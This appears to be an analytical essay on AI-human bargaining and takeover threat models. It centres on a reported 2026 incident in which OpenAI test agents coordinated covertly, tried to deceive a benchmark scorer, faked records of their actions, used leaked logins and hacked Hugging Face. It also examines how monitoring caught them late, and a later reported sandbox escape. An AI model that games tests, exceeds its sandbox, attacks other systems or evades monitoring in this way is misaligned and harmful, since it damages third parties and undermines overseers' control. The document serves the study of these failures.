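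To copy an AI's strategy, humans also need the means to carry it out. If the AI's advantage comes from millions of skilled copies, humans need millions of skilled AIs that work for them. Barak and Edelman expect people to have such tools, but in Karnofsky's scenario most of the AIs that people rely on may be helping the other side. People who use only AIs they can check will be safer but perhaps slower. The assumption that humans can copy the strategy therefore depends on whether trustworthy AIs can do nearly as well as untrustworthy ones.

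Some strategies would not help an opponent who copied them. Humans need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI needs electricity and working machines. If an AI could threaten things that only humans need, people would not gain the same bargaining power by making the same threat. They would have to threaten something the AI needs, and their ability to do so would depend on how much of its equipment they still controlled.

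Humans are also divided. If 99 human groups each hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and the AI holds another 1 per cent, no group is weaker than the AI. But some groups may ally with it against their rivals, like the two players who combined against the third in the coin game. Copies of one AI might cooperate much more easily than 99 governments and companies, though that too depends on the copies having the same goals.

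*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical model published in November, adds that humans may not keep their initial advantages. In the model, AIs at first need people for labour, chips and electricity, so both sides gain from cooperating. As AIs become more capable and independent, they gain bargaining power and would lose less from a conflict, while humans would lose more. Cooperation then lasts only if the AIs remain sufficiently aligned with humans. The model assumes that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, so it isn't evidence that they will. A very capable AI that still depended on human-run power stations would not fit this assumption.

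The paper therefore recommends tracking how much AIs depend on people, as well as how capable they are. It also recommends keeping the ability to make AIs worse off if bargaining fails, and binding them to future terms while people can still halt the change. Finally, it recommends that the penalty for an AI that breaks ranks be, on average, at least as large as the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to humans.

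Suppose that share is 20 per cent of all resources, and an AI can gain it by ignoring human interests. If people catch the AI half the time, the penalty has to be worth at least 40 per cent of all resources to deter it. If they catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to be worth 200 per cent, which is more than all the resources that exist. No penalty is large enough when the chance of detection is below 20 per cent.

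## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: many parallel attempts and their discovery

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how likely people are to catch AIs that break the rules, which is hard to work out from theory. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents.

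Three researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents wanted access to other people's computers to try to cheat on a test, not as a bid for dominance.

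### The test behind the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a program and a weakness in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not let anyone reach the string. OpenAI says in its report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

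Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they had read the research paper on the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained the string. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks. Instead, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from records stored on Hugging Face.

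Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker was looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to get answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They used AI to analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60 per cent. Roughly 30 per cent were mainly after solutions or other agents' records.

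Their account is better supported because they could read the agents' written reasoning and Hugging Face could not. But they did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, since the same records might have served both purposes.

### Pooling discoveries

The agents did not set out to attack Hugging Face. On 9 July one of them noticed a restricted dataset there that might be useful, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day another agent found working logins that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. After a second agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds of others left their tasks to join in, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. That afternoon an agent ran its first command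 on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours later.

No agent had to foresee this sequence, because only one had to make each discovery and the rest could then start from it. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a one in 500 chance of making any particular one. A lone agent has a one in 125 million chance of making all three. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all three is about one in 180,000. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent makes a particular discovery is about 75 per cent, and the chance that the group gets all three is about 43 per cent.

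The real advantage was probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to try the same things, and the main coordinator complained of duplicated effort. The advantage also depends on the target. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a commentary by Martin Alderson, who points out that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code through a very large number of interfaces. An attacker therefore has more places to look than at most companies.

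Pooling also let the work outlast individual agents, each of which had a limited computing budget. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated much of the work. Agents near the end of their budgets sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others, some only after other agents pressed them. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

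### Short plans and wrong forecasts

The agents did badly when they tried to forecast. Their computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and they tried to predict when, because a reset might help one of their schemes. One agent predicted the next wave of resets from very little data, and others soon showed that it was wrong. Large waves around midnight on 11 July then surprised the group. Afterwards some agents set up software that recorded each reset as it happened, much as managers on the Colorado River watch lake levels instead of trying to forecast a drought.

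The agents did some planning. The main coordinator divided the search for a way to deceive the scorer into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through others. But these plans covered only hours or days, and the attack on Hugging Face was not one of the coordinator's priorities. The coordinator joined the attack partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them, hoping to find something useful.

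Searching in parallel took little time, since hundreds of agents could follow different leads at once. It wasted a great deal of computing power, but OpenAI was paying for that. The agents also had trouble coordinating. Some ignored requests from other agents to hold off on certain actions. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none replied.

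The agents did not need to predict which lead would succeed, but they still depended on certain conditions holding. Stolen logins had to keep working, messages had to come from the agents named as their senders, and OpenAI had to keep running the agents. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

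The third failure did the most damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Having hundreds of agents gave little protection against a common cause of failure, because they all depended on one company's computers. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power, so they could not pay for replacements.

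It is unclear how much of the agents' success came from their numbers. To find out, researchers would have to give a few agents the same total computing budget, or run 1,200 agents that cannot communicate. The view that a lone agent would have failed is a judgement based on messages and transcripts, not on such an experiment.

It is also unclear how much the agents improvised. About 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that had trained while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. Some of what looks like improvisation in July may therefore have been a habit that training had rewarded.

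### From traces to understanding

Agents can leave traces that nobody notices, and people can notice something without understanding it. At OpenAI these stages were weeks apart:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message, asking for a missing file | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents go on using the board |
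| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are using the board | Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system | Staff repair it, but the leaders responsible for incidents do not see the significance of the board, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face does not know whose agents they are |
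| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests | They see no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen logins it has found | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same attack |

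The agents left traces for two weeks before OpenAI first recorded seeing the board, and for almost ten weeks before the company recognised its role in the attack. That recognition depended on a lucky exchange. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

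The alert of 27 June is the most troubling entry. The staff who responded found both the test and the message board, so the company had the main facts two weeks before the attack. But they judged that the activity could continue, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its importance.

Hugging Face did better at noticing the intrusion. Its security monitoring, which included AI tools that look for unusual activity, detected it, according to Metz in *Pacing Trust*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, said in November that its security team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. He explained that this parallel activity soon showed that it was no ordinary human attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company also used AI to reconstruct events in hours instead of days, according to its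 own account quoted in *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*. But when it disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was responsible, according to the podcast SuperDataScience.

Making many attempts helped the agents find a way in, but it also made them easier to notice. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and each one was another chance of discovery, just as each extra hidden weapons site is.

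### Caught, but late

One could find the incident reassuring, because the agents' activity was very conspicuous, Hugging Face shut them out about two and a half days after they got in, and OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms three times. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to this test or a similar one.

But the agents went from a first command to administrator-level control in less than 13 hours, while Hugging Face took days to remove them and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. A group with a more harmful aim could have done serious damage in that time.

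Both readings concern agents that hardly tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human detection, although the agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked records of their actions, mostly small tests. A group that cared about hiding from people would probably have been harder to notice, but it would also have had to send fewer messages and make fewer attempts, which would have made it much slower.

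The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that we know about OpenAI's failures only because its agents attacked another company. This is more plausible for the public than for OpenAI. OpenAI would have found some of the failures anyway, since its staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, before they suspected any link to Hugging Face.

In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state also accuses it of ignoring warning signs. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. If the figures are right, the public knows about only around a third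 of the incidents and cannot tell whether the others were harder to notice.

### What the investigators could not check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the group. They caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the perspective of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they cannot rule out that it deceived them. This matters for any claim about what large groups of agents can do, because such errors would most affect the most striking stories.

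The records seem fairly complete, covering just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. But the investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the quality of the company's response. It also did not determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

METR accepted free computing credits but no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, the report omits nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

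### How close to a takeover?

One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used to calculate how many copies of an AI a developer could run. Writing for herself, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent typically altered a test or read an answer file. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then weaken the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work.

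One reader objected that most routes to a takeover would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months referred only to the first step, which is the better reading of her argument. A third doubted that "rogue" was the right word, since communicating with others or influencing the scorer might help a system trying very hard to finish a task.

Breunig, in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains more generally that press coverage exaggerates the models' agency and hides the people who trained and tested them. OpenAI's report partly supports him, because it says the company had trained its research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. But that training does not make the behaviour less dangerous, because the company did not foresee how the two abilities would combine.

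Cotra is right that 1,200 cooperating agents are a large step beyond one agent cheating alone. Calling it "halfway" is harder to defend, because nobody knows how to measure the distance. The incident provides little evidence about whether agents could obtain their own computers or hide from people for months, and a takeover that began inside an AI company would require at least the ability to hide for that long.

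### Detection since July

OpenAI says it is extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. When the system detects worrying activity, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.

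In October, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July but had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If so, OpenAI now notices much faster than it did in May, but can still be slow to act. Two hours is about 15 per cent of the time the agents took in July to get from their first command to administrator-level control.

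The new monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. In July the agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which at least one suspected nobody was recording. They had also read the research paper on their test and changed their behaviour because of it. Future agents could also read about the monitoring, and might then be more careful about what they write.
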